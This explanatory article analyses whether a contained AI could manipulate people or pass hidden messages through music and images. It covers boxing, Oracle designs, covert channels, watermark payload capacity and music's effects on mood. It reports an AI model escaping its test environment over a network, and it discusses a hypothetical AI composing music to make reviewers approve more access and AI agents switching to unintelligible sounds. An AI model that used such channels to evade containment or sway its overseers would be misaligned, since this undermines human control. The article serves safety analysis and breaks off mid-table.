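# Can music and images carry manipulation out of a contained AI system?

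## Contained AI systems and the outputs they are allowed

A contained AI system can affect the world only through outputs its operators allow. The operators cut its network connections, run it on separate hardware or inside restrictive software, and decide what it may output, such as answers to questions, code, pictures or music. Researchers also call this practice boxing, confinement or sandboxing. It lets people study or use a system they do not yet trust.

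Most writing on the weak points of containment concerns text. The worry is that the system will talk its operator into something through what it writes. Operators can add a text filter, an automatic check that scans written output or transcripts of audio and blocks whatever breaks a rule. Such a filter can do little with music or images, because the transcript of an instrumental piece is blank and most photographs contain no words. Whether a contained system could influence people through them depends on how sounds and pictures can affect people, which is mostly a question for psychology, and on what other checks would detect.

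### Why isolate a system at all

Developers usually contain an AI system so they can test it safely. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. Developers test such a system to find out what it can do and what it aims at. But if it is capable enough, the test itself may be dangerous, and the developers cannot know that before they run it.

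One illustration is a system whose only objective is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory field can hold, 2³¹ − 1. A system that found the same bugs would receive an enormous reward for breaking the game's rules. If the software around the game could register a still higher number, pursuing reward would lead the system to flaws in the console emulator and then in the computer that runs it. The system could do all this without any hostility towards people. A container is meant to stop this sequence early and to let developers see that it has begun.

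In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) describe containment as a tool for developing systems that have better safety properties of their own, such as a willingness to let people correct them, and not as a lasting answer. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) called restricted environments temporary measures at best, though he also holds the much stronger view that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

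Containment was hypothetical in 2016. It is now ordinary practice at the largest developers, and it sometimes fails. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model being tested on an information-search task reached a public chatbot through a network service intended for another purpose, although it did not have permission to use the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company then stopped training its most advanced models, its second such pause in less than three months. Training resumed on 1 October. According to the news agency IANS, in *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI has since trained its most advanced models without access to the live internet. The company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security, and said the rule would stay until safeguards improve.

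OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) made the rule part of a wider scheme in which models stay in sandboxes during research and a central mechanism can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures govern what a model can reach over a network, but they do not determine what staff may safely read, look at or listen to.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before there were capable AI systems to contain. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants the result, but does not want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that the customer can find evidence of a faulty program in its wrong results, but will generally see no sign that a program has leaked data.

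He then listed ways for data to get out. The program could write them to a file that its owner can open. It could encode them in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. Less obviously, it could alternate between heavy computation and heavy use of the disk, and a second program on the same machine could read the changes in performance as ones and zeros. This signal would be noisy and slow, but codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect on the machine is not zero.

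Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because it is meant to carry information, and the load on the machine a covert channel, because it is not. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives another example of a covert channel, in which a system that controls its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code.

Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to guarantee its confinement. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed masking instead, in which the customer, rather than the program, determines what goes into every channel. For example, if the vendor publishes its prices, the customer can work out the bill and send it with the order. Where masking is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage but limit it. A suitably restricted bill can leak only a few bits, or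 a few tens of bits.

Much of this applies to AI, with two differences. Lampson's definition lets the confined program tell its caller anything, because the caller is the party he wants to protect. The operator of a contained AI system is in the caller's position but is also a possible target of manipulation. Masking also fails, because nobody can calculate the correct song in advance the way a customer can calculate the correct bill, and anyone who could would not need the system to compose it. The remaining safeguard is a limit on capacity, but a song or a picture can carry much more information than a bill.

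### Answers, conversations and images

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed creating AI inside a simulated world from which no information leaks. He remarked that a strictly leakproof system would be pointless, because people must at least observe it to get anything from it, and what they observe has already come out and affected them. He therefore focused largely on keeping information about the outside world from getting in, including information about how the observers react. In music, this information is listener feedback, meaning any signal about a listener's reaction that returns to the system and can guide its next output. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a stricter confinement protocol, which he hoped might at least delay harm.

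The point about observation is strongest for an Oracle, the usual name for an AI system that may only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observed that even if the box around the Oracle is perfect, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". Their model is deliberately pessimistic. The Oracle chooses one output from a set, at least one output in the set would eventually lead people to release the Oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward. An Oracle that maximises reward and can identify that output will choose it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that such an output exists so that they could ask which designs would be safe even if it did. Their model gives no evidence that one exists for real people.

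Operators can limit an Oracle's output in two ways. A low-bandwidth Oracle may choose only from a short list of answers that its operators already consider safe, at the extreme just *yes* and *no*. Operators could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. They would still have to watch for combinations of safe messages. If every 5-bit message is safe, there are 32 safe messages, but two Oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer can together produce 1,024 answers that nobody has vetted.

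The other design, the counterfactual Oracle, removes the incentive to manipulate readers and puts no limit on the length of answers. On a small, random share of occasions, people never see the answer, and an automatic system scores it against what later happens. On all other occasions, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity the Oracle had to predict, *S* scores the answer against that quantity, and *I* is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 when people see it. Persuading a reader therefore cannot increase the reward.

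Neither design transfers easily to music. A system limited to a list of approved songs could choose among them but not compose new ones. The counterfactual scheme needs an outcome that a machine can check without any person having seen the answer, such as a share price in three months' time. A machine could check whether a song is good only if a program stood in for the listener's judgement, and the system would then be composing to get a high score from that program.

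According to the abstract of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Oracles are strictly safer than general AI systems, but people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may simply come to depend on the Oracle. Dependence matters here because a steady supply of good answers, or perhaps good songs, would create it without any clever message.

Babcock and colleagues gave developers rough advice based on these worries. They wrote that past some level of intelligence, developers should not let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations, and that at a higher level, even log files and performance figures call for great care. They did not treat a narrower channel as safe. A system that produces images might hide messages in them, or might craft a file that exploits a flaw in the software that opens it. An operator who accepts only pictures instead of chat therefore prevents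 back-and-forth argument, which is a real gain, but the pictures can still carry a lot of information.

How much containment a developer will accept depends on how much it reduces the system's usefulness. Restricting output to a few multiple-choice questions would keep a system from persuading people to release it but make it much less useful, so Babcock and colleagues class that as heavy containment. In their later guidelines, medium containment includes preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. For a music generator, that measure may matter more than inspecting individual songs, since it limits what the system can learn about a particular listener.

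Some people have tried to test whether a contained AI could persuade a human to release it by playing the AI-box game, in which one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. Ruby and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists five games by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. The AI player won many but not all of them. The evidence is weak because the games were informal, Yudkowsky has not published his transcripts, his gatekeepers were people who had approached him, and all the players were humans who used text chat and knew that nothing would really escape.

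### What counts as manipulation, and how large is an effect

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or distorts a person's reasoning rather than giving them reasons. Developers have begun to treat it as a distinct risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that covers harmful manipulation alongside risks such as offensive hacking.

A song that cheers up a willing listener is not manipulating her, because she chose it for that purpose, knows roughly what it is doing, can switch it off, and has not been led into a bad decision. Suppose instead that an AI system composed the same song to make reviewers less wary, and that an engineer listening to it approves a request to give the system more access that she would otherwise have refused. The change in mood might be identical in both cases, but the second is manipulation because the engineer's mood influenced a decision to which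 it was irrelevant, without her knowing. People will disagree about cases in between, such as slow music in a shop. A study which finds that music changes mood has therefore found at most one ingredient of manipulation.

Psychologists usually describe mood on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or calm a person is. Researchers measure arousal by asking people how they feel or by recording signs such as heart rate. Contentment and excitement are both pleasant but differ in arousal, while fear and excitement can be similar in arousal but very different in valence. An influence can therefore change a person's mood on one scale without changing it on the other.

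To compare studies that use different questionnaires, researchers convert their results to an effect size, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary within a group. Suppose one group hears a cheerful song, another sits in silence, and everyone then rates their mood from 0 to 100. The listeners average 62 and the others 57, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points. The effect size is (62 − 57) ÷ 20, or 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

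With an effect of that size, if the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener will report a better mood than a randomly chosen non-listener about 57 times in 100, where chance would give 50. At an effect size of 0.8, the figure is about 71. A small effect is therefore a poor way to get one particular engineer to do one particular thing. It could still matter if operators release the song to millions of people, or if the system gets many attempts.

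### Three routes through one file

Arguments about music and images as a way out of containment tend to run together three routes that need different evidence.

One route is to change a listener's state, making them calmer, sadder, more excited or more trusting. People tend to have this route in mind when they speak of the power of music. A changed state helps a contained system only if it then alters a choice that matters, so evidence about mood covers just the first step.

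Music and images can also shift what a person believes or perceives, possibly without changing their mood. A sung lyric can make a claim, a realistic picture can suggest that something happened, and a small change to an image's pixels, called a perturbation, might influence what a viewer thinks it shows. A text filter can help somewhat with lyrics, because they have a transcript, but very little with pictures.

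The last is passing a hidden message to a third party. Here the human listener is only a courier. An operator posts a generated picture online, feeling and believing exactly what he did before, and a program elsewhere that knows the code extracts the message. Security researchers call this steganography. In Lampson's terms the picture is a legitimate channel that carries more than its owner bargained for. Babcock and colleagues mention hidden messages in images that might be for the researchers themselves or for distant third parties, and add that the action which finally frees a system could look harmless, especially to a non-expert who sees no significance in plugging something in. Proof that a file can hold a hidden message reveals nothing about whether the file can sway a listener, and the reverse is equally true. (A file that attacks the software which opens it is a separate danger again,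 and a matter for ordinary computer security.)

Nobody appears to have tested the whole scenario. Such a test would need a contained system with an aim its operators oppose, music or images as its only output, a real human audience, and a measure of whether those people then did something they would otherwise have refused to do. The AI-box games had human players and used text. OpenAI's September incident was an escape over a network, with nobody to persuade. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues wrote that existing studies of the human side were informal and dealt with persuading people to open the container on purpose. They added that nobody had yet explored how a system might get people to open one by accident. An accidental opening seems more likely than a deliberate one if the system can only send out songs and pictures.

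## How much information music and images carry, and how much reaches a person

Music and image files usually hold far more data than text. Three minutes of uncompressed music take up about as much storage as sixty novels. But a contained system can influence a person only through the part of a file that changes something in the listener or viewer, and available estimates suggest that this part is tiny. Even so, a very small amount of information can tip a decision.

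### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information by the uncertainty it removes. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy of a quantity *Y* is the average uncertainty about its value:

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of each possible value *y*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses heads every time will nearly always be right.

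Mutual information is the number of bits one learns about one quantity by knowing another:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

The last term is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*. For example, *X* could be the track a system plays and *Y* the listener's mood afterwards. If the track makes no difference to mood, knowing which track was played removes no uncertainty about the listener's mood, so the mutual information is zero.

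The mutual information between a track and a listener's response is the same in both directions, so it can never exceed the entropy of the choice of track. *An Information Theoretic Approach Towards Assessing Perceptual Audio Quality using EEG* (2015) applied this limit to listeners' brain responses to two equally likely kinds of audio. However detailed the recording, it could give at most 1 bit of information about which kind the listener had heard.

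A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it can achieve with any choice of input probabilities. Suppose a listener hears either a happy or a sad tune and mistakes one for the other one time in ten. If the two are equally common, each tune conveys 0.53 bits, which is the channel's capacity. If four tunes in five are happy, the average falls to 0.36 bits, because the listener could guess most of them without hearing them. Kerr and Scharp (2020), in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, used calculations like these to build a theory of how emotions pass between people and animals. The theory's basic quantities are the probability of each emotion and the probability of an error in transmission.

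Each step in a chain of causes can lose information about the source but cannot add any. If a track affects a person's mood only through what she hears, her mood cannot contain more information about the track than what she hears does. The step that passes on the least information therefore limits the whole chain, however large the original file is.

### What the files hold

Audio on a compact disc has two stereo channels, each with 44,100 samples a second and 16 bits per sample. That comes to 1,411,200 bits a second, or about 254 million bits for a three-minute song. An uncompressed image 1,024 pixels square, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, is about 25 million bits.

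Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 25 characters a second, counting spaces. Shannon estimated that each character of English carries only about one bit because the language is so predictable, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the same figure. Reading therefore delivers roughly 25 bits a second. The data rate of CD audio is about 56,000 times that.

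That ratio overstates music's advantage, because it compares an uncompressed file with text stripped of all redundancy. Computers usually store plain English text at 8 bits per character, which gives 200 bits a second and a ratio of about 7,000. Sounds and pictures are also full of redundancy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews some of the evidence. The lossless audio format FLAC shrinks speech recordings to about 30% of their size, and a language model used as a compressor shrinks them to about 16%. For small pieces of photographs, the figures are 59% with PNG and 43% with the language model.

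Compression can remove much more data if the copy need not be exact. According to the same review, telephone systems carry intelligible speech at 4,750 to 23,850 bits per second, compared with 705,600 per ear at CD quality. For images, a generative model can redraw a realistic picture from a caption and a little extra data, at 0.003 bits per pixel. At that rate, the square image above needs about 3,100 bits instead of 25 million. The redrawn picture will differ from the original in many details, but most viewers would describe the two similarly.

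So the files really are large, even after compression, but most of their bits encode details that people would not miss.

### What people take in

Zheng and Meister surveyed almost a century of measurements of how fast people act, perceive and remember. The method is to work out how many distinct outcomes a person can select among in a task, then divide the information in that choice by the time taken. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that this rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, such as which key the typist presses, but not slight differences in how hard.

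The rate stays low even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying a cube that could have been in any of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards managed about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister put the typical rate on the order of 10 bits a second and compared it with the roughly one billion bits a second that reach the senses, a hundred million times as much.

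Some of their entries are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Vision* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 40 bits a second for sight, out of the roughly one megabyte a second that the retina sends to the brain. At that rate, someone who looks at a generated picture for five seconds would recognise about 200 bits of it.

The best-known figure for speech is 39 bits a second. It comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading aloud 15 short texts with similar meanings in every language. The researchers multiplied each speaker's syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which they estimated from separate written sources. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits on average and a Vietnamese one 8.0, while individual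 speakers averaged between 4.3 and 9.1 syllables a second. But speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, and the information rate clusters around 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

This conflicts with the lower figure less than it seems to. Zheng and Meister point out that the calculation still includes much of the redundancy of language, so the true rate must be lower. They estimate that a person listening comfortably to an English presentation takes in about 13 bits a second. Either way, a rate measured on speech is a generous estimate for sung lyrics. The rate also matters for spoken persuasion by AI, which depends partly on how many words a minute reach the listener.

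McBride, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Information and motor constraints shape melodic diversity across cultures*, found that folk melodies from many societies keep to a limited information rate, which they link to human memory. According to the review *Expressing emotions through music*, listeners identify happiness, anger, sadness, fear and tenderness in music with an accuracy above 0.7. If the five emotions are equally likely and the errors spread evenly, an accuracy of 0.7 corresponds to about 0.84 bits per excerpt, out of a possible 2.32. This figure measures only recognition, and a listener can recognise that a piece is sad without becoming sadder.

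### Whether the limit applies to mood

All these tasks have correct answers, and most require deliberate effort. A change in mood involves neither, so limits on typing or card memory don't necessarily limit music's effect on mood.

Xie and Alanwar cite a comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the 10-bit limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. The New York Times (2024) quoted Sauerbrei as saying that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar also note that speech conveys the speaker's identity, emotion and prosody (the rhythm and melody of the voice), which are not included in the 39 bits a second that Coupé and colleagues counted.

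The objection is correct that the typist's 10 bits a second does not show that music has no effect on mood. But this does not mean that mood absorbs information at a high rate, and Zheng and Meister's reply to the point about unconscious processing suggests the opposite. They discuss kittens raised among vertical black and white stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, which partly reorganised the visual part of their brains. Even if a kitten's brain had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. They also discuss dopamine, whose overall concentration in the retina alters processing across the entire field of view within minutes. Changing that single quantity requires little information from outside.

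In both cases a few bits have a wide effect, and mood may well work in a similar way. Mood can be described with just two numbers, valence and arousal, yet it can affect many of a person's judgements at once. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) goes much further, arguing that a person's current state determines which incoming signals reach consciousness at all, so anyone who wants to change outcomes should work on the state rather than the conscious channel. This is a position paper, and it does not show that a song can change someone's state enough to matter.

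### From effect sizes to bits

A direct estimate has to start from how much mood changes. Suppose a system plays one of two equally likely tracks. Listeners' moods after each track follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages differ by the effect size *d*.

For someone who knows which track played, the remaining variance in mood (the square of the standard deviation) is 1. For someone who does not know, it is 1 + *d*²/4, because each average lies *d*/2 away from the midpoint between them. The entropy of a bell curve rises with half the logarithm of its variance, so the mutual information is approximately

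*I* ≈ ½ log₂(1 + *d*²/4) ≈ 0.18*d*²

The middle expression treats the two overlapping curves combined as a single bell curve, which is nearly true at ordinary effect sizes. The simpler expression on the right holds when *d* is small. The table uses the middle one. Its last column shows how often an observer who knows both averages and sees one listener's mood rating would correctly guess which track had played, where chance would give 50.

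| Effect size *d* | Information from one play (bits) | Correct guesses in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 0.007 | 54 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 0.044 | 60 |
| 0.8 (large) | 0.11 | 66 |

At a medium effect size, a three-minute song of 254 million bits conveys about 1/23 of a bit to the listener's mood, or roughly one part in six billion. The values of *d* here are conventional benchmarks, and experiments are needed to measure how large an effect real music has.

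A bigger catalogue would not help the system much, because the amount of information conveyed depends on how widely the tracks' average effects are spread compared with the spread among listeners. If thousands of tracks had average effects that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, the choice among them would convey only 0.11 bits, the same as a choice between two tracks that differ by 0.8. Counting arousal as well as valence could roughly double the total, if the two responded independently.

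Knowing the listener probably helps more. Part of the variation in any group comes from lasting differences between people, such as how cheerful they usually are. Suppose those differences account for half the variance, and the system knows what is normal for the listener. The effect is then about 1.4 times larger relative to the remaining variation, and the information doubles, though it is still under a quarter of a bit for a large effect.

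### Why a fraction of a bit can matter

Music may be an unsafe output even though it conveys little information. One play of a track with a large effect on mood conveys about a ninth of a bit, while a yes-or-no answer from an Oracle can convey 1 bit. But operators approve both of the Oracle's answers in advance, and nobody has vetted what a slight change of mood might lead to.

The decisions that matter in containment also carry little information. An engineer's decision whether to give a system more access has an entropy of at most 1 bit, or about 0.08 bits if she approves only one such request in a hundred.

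Suppose she hears a certain track before half of the requests, and it doubles her approval rate on those occasions from 1% to 2%. The mutual information between the track and her decision is then about 0.0012 bits. Even a small effect on mood, at *d* = 0.2, conveys about six times as much. If the track influences her only through her mood, her decision cannot carry more information about the track than her mood does, but a doubling fits well within that limit. The channel's low capacity therefore doesn't rule out such an effect, though this calculation doesn't show that any music can produce it.

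The difference between a 1% and a 2% approval rate matters more when requests are repeated. Over 100 independent requests, a 1% rate gives a 63% chance of at least one approval, and a 2% rate gives 87%. Requests to the same engineer probably aren't independent, because the engineer may grow suspicious after the fifth similar one or stop noticing the music. Requests to different people would be closer to independent. If 1,000 people each review one request, the expected number of approvals rises from 10 to 20, and a single approval may be enough for the system.

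Mutual information also has a weakness as a measure of harm, because it doesn't count how many people are affected. If a system chooses between two tracks, its listeners' moods can together carry at most 1 bit of information about which track it picked, whether there are ten listeners or a million. But the number of people whose mood shifts can keep growing with the audience.

Mutual information is a better guide to how reliably an output determines one person's response, and the figures in the table are fairly reassuring on that point.

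### Messages for a machine

For a hidden message to a third party, the file's raw capacity matters a great deal and these numbers hardly matter, because a program at the other end can read parts of the file that no person notices.

Computer security has long had standards for such leaks. The best known are in the US government's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first appeared in August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The Orange Book calls a covert channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeds 100 bits a second. Many computer terminals ran at roughly that speed at the time, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could output it. Channels that can carry less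 than 1 bit a second at most are acceptable "in most application environments". The reasoning, much like Lampson's, is that some slow leaks are so deeply built into a system that removing them would cost too much.

A channel running at 1 bit a second, which the Orange Book treats as acceptable, could still leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. If music's influence on mood is treated as a channel, a three-minute track with a medium effect conveys about 0.0002 bits a second, some 4,000 times less than that lower threshold. The Orange Book's thresholds were meant to keep secrets from getting out and were never a test of whether an output could sway someone.

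The best public evidence on how much a sound file can hide comes from watermarking, in which developers embed an inaudible message, called the payload, in audio, usually to record where it came from. *Multi-bit Audio Watermarking* (2025) embedded 16 bits in ten-second clips of music, or 1.6 bits a second, and had people rate the sound quality. *MARC* (2026), which deals with AI-generated audio, settled on 12 bits because a larger payload left less audio to carry each part of the message and made the watermark less robust. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) lists the payloads of three established systems as 16 bits for AudioSeal, 32 for WavMark and 32 or 40 for SilentCipher. One ordinary watermark carries about as much as the few tens of bits that Lampson thought a carefully restricted bill might leak, an amount he was prepared to accept.

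Larger payloads are possible, but they reduce audio quality. *GAMW* (2026) raised the payload in synthetic speech from 16 to 100 bits. In clean conditions, its decoder still recovered more than 99% of the bits with both speech generators tested. PESQ, an automatic score of speech quality, fell only from about 4.3 to 4.1. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* reached 1,160 bits, enough to include a digital signature, but its PESQ score dropped from 4.20 at 16 bits to 3.52.

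The highest rates, 16,000 to 64,000 bits a second, come from *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026), for audio with 16,000 samples a second. At the top rate, a one-minute recording could hold 3.8 million hidden bits, close to the text of a novel. Rates range from 1.6 to 64,000 bits a second largely because the designers had different aims. *MelShield* (2026) explains that a bigger payload tends to reduce sound quality or make the message harder to recover after someone has altered the file. Designers of provenance marks accept a small payload so that it will survive everyday handling. An operator who passes on generated files unaltered should assume a capacity nearer 64,000 bits a second.

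Developers already routinely hide payloads in generated media. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID system. A decoder detects the watermark and can then read a payload of several bits, which helps trace where the image came from. The paper describes the same trade-off between quality, robustness and payload size that designers of audio watermarks face. The model card for Google DeepMind's music generator *Lyria 3* (2026) lists SynthID watermarking among its safeguards but doesn't give the payload size.

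None of this watermark data influences a listener. *MelShield* requires the correct key to recover its message, and decoding with a wrong key should give much the same result as decoding audio with no watermark. A listener has neither the key nor a decoder. If a watermark is truly inaudible, the mutual information between its payload and the listener's mood is zero, regardless of the payload's size.

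Machines can also exchange messages openly through sound. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two AI voice agents began a conversation in English. After a few sentences, each confirmed that the other was an AI, and they switched to modem-like sounds that people could hear but not understand.

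## What music does to mood and arousal

Experiments provide measured effect sizes that can replace the conventional ones used above. In studies mostly of exercise and anxiety, music improved people's reported feelings by about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations on average, compared with no music. Results varied widely, and a study of ordinary daily listening found a much smaller change.

### How sound without words changes a listener's state

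In 2013, the psychologist Patrik Juslin proposed eight mechanisms by which music arouses emotion. Some need only the sound, while others depend on the listener's past experiences. *Effects of Music in Exercise and Sport* (Terry, Karageorghis and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes a piece's internal properties, such as rhythm, melody and harmony, from external ones, such as its place in a culture. The distinction matters for containment because a system that knows nothing about its listeners can still control the sound.

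The brain-stem reflex depends the least on the listener. The brain stem responds to basic features of a sound that could signal an urgent event. Fast, loud music therefore raises arousal automatically, and a sudden crash does so even in someone who has never heard the piece.

Another effect that depends mainly on the sound is rhythmic entrainment, in which bodily rhythms such as breathing and heartbeat tend to drift towards the rhythm of the music. *Music listening and stress recovery in healthy individuals* (Adiasto, Beckers and colleagues, 2022) describes one account, in which the brain stem tracks tempo, pitch and loudness and the nervous system changes in step. In experiments the paper cites, gradual changes in tempo predicted similar changes in heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. Listeners may then sense the change in their bodies and feel an emotion that fits it.

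Emotional contagion happens when a listener perceives an emotion in music and starts to feel some of it too. For example, a slow, quiet, low melody shares features with a sad person's voice, and Juslin suggests that the brain responds to both in a similar way. This can happen the first time someone hears a piece.

Musical expectancy depends on experience that many listeners share. People who grow up with a style learn, mostly without noticing, which notes and chords tend to follow which. Music can then create tension by delaying an expected chord and relief by supplying it. A composer can count on this effect with a large audience that knows the style, though someone from a different musical tradition may miss it.

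Conditioning and memory are more personal. In evaluative conditioning, a tune that has often accompanied something pleasant or unpleasant comes to produce the same feeling on its own, even if the listener has forgotten the connection. In episodic memory, a tune brings back a particular event, such as a wedding or a funeral, and the emotion that went with it. Millions of people share some associations. Terry and colleagues give the example of Vangelis's *Chariots of Fire*, which brings Olympic glory to mind. A new piece has no such associations unless it quotes or imitates something familiar.

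The scenes people picture while listening to music depend on both the sound and the listener, and people react to what they picture. In *Mind-Wandering during Personal Music Listening in Everyday Life*, Taruffi (2021) found that people listening to mostly unfamiliar instrumental music reported visual images on 19% of occasions, and 63% of those images were related to the music. In an earlier experiment that Taruffi describes, participants watched a figure travelling towards a distant landmark, then closed their eyes and imagined the rest of the journey while music played. The choice of piece systematically changed the vividness and emotional tone of the imagined journey.

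Aesthetic judgement, the last on Juslin's list, depends heavily on the listener. A person may be moved because they find a piece beautiful, skilful or original, while someone with other tastes may find it dull. Knowing who or what composed the piece could also affect the judgement.

A system with no information about its audience could therefore work through reflexes, entrainment, contagion and the expectations of a common style. To use private memories and associations, it would have to learn about the individual. This list of mechanisms is a theory, though, and several can act at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Adiasto and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind music's effects on stress remain unclear, and they add distraction from unpleasant thoughts as another candidate.

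### Dopamine and the pleasure of music

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain with a large role in reward and motivation. The review *Biological principles for music and mental health* describes brain scans in which dopamine activity surged in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward, when music gave people chills. Another review, *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, reports that a nearby region, the caudate, is more involved while people anticipate the music. The same review mentions work that found no change in dopamine levels after music.

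Scans cannot show whether dopamine causes the pleasure, so Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) tested this with drugs in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*. In three separate sessions, each of 27 healthy people took levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine's action; and lactose, as a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff testing them knew who had taken what, and the study compared each person's responses across the three sessions.

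*Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music*, a summary from the University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience, describes a study with sessions at least a week apart. Participants heard their own favourite songs and ten pop singles by performers such as Katy Perry and Taylor Swift. They rated their pleasure while each song played and again for the song as a whole, and said how much of their own money they would pay for it. The researchers also recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly and is a common sign of arousal.

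Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased participants' pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it again, while risperidone reduced both. Participants offered more money for songs on levodopa than on risperidone, and risperidone made it harder for them to experience chills. Skin conductance changed in the same direction as the ratings. The drugs also altered arousal when participants won or lost money in a separate task, so music appears to draw on a general reward system.

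This is good evidence that musical pleasure has a physical cause that researchers can strengthen or weaken. The experiment did not measure how much a song changes mood, because every session included music and only the drugs varied. The songs also had words, and many were old favourites, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of unfamiliar sound.

People differ in how much dopamine matters to their enjoyment. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic signalling modulates reward-driven music memory consolidation*, gave similar drugs to 29 people who then heard unfamiliar excerpts. The excerpts' pleasantness changed for listeners who were more sensitive to musical reward. Music would presumably give a system less influence over a listener who cares little for it.

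Opioids, another group of chemicals the brain uses in reward, produced a less clear result. Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues (2023), in *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure*, gave 21 people an opioid, an opioid blocker and a placebo in separate sessions. Neither drug changed how much pleasure or how many chills participants reported, but at moments of high pleasure, skin conductance was greater after the opioid than after the blocker. A bodily sign of arousal can therefore change while the listener's report stays the same, which is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable measures of one feeling.

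### Average effects across many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more precise studies more weight. Researchers report a 95% interval around the average, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. They often also report *I*², the percentage of the variation among results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. When *I*² is high, the average may describe few situations well.

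The largest body of evidence comes from studies of exercise. Terry and colleagues combined 139 studies with 3,599 participants. More recently, *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* (2025) pooled 507 effect sizes from 59 studies. The two reviews probably include many of the same experiments, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

*Psychological effects of music listening habits on emotional wellbeing and cognitive performance* (Liu, 2026) reviews research on adults, including older people and patients with dementia or a history of stroke. One outcome was state anxiety, meaning how anxious a person feels at that moment. Adiasto and colleagues pooled 14 experiments on healthy adults only, with 706 participants and 90 effect sizes. Participants went through something stressful and were then given either music or a control such as silence, white noise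 or an audiobook.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Studies | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* | Valence | 59 in all | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) |
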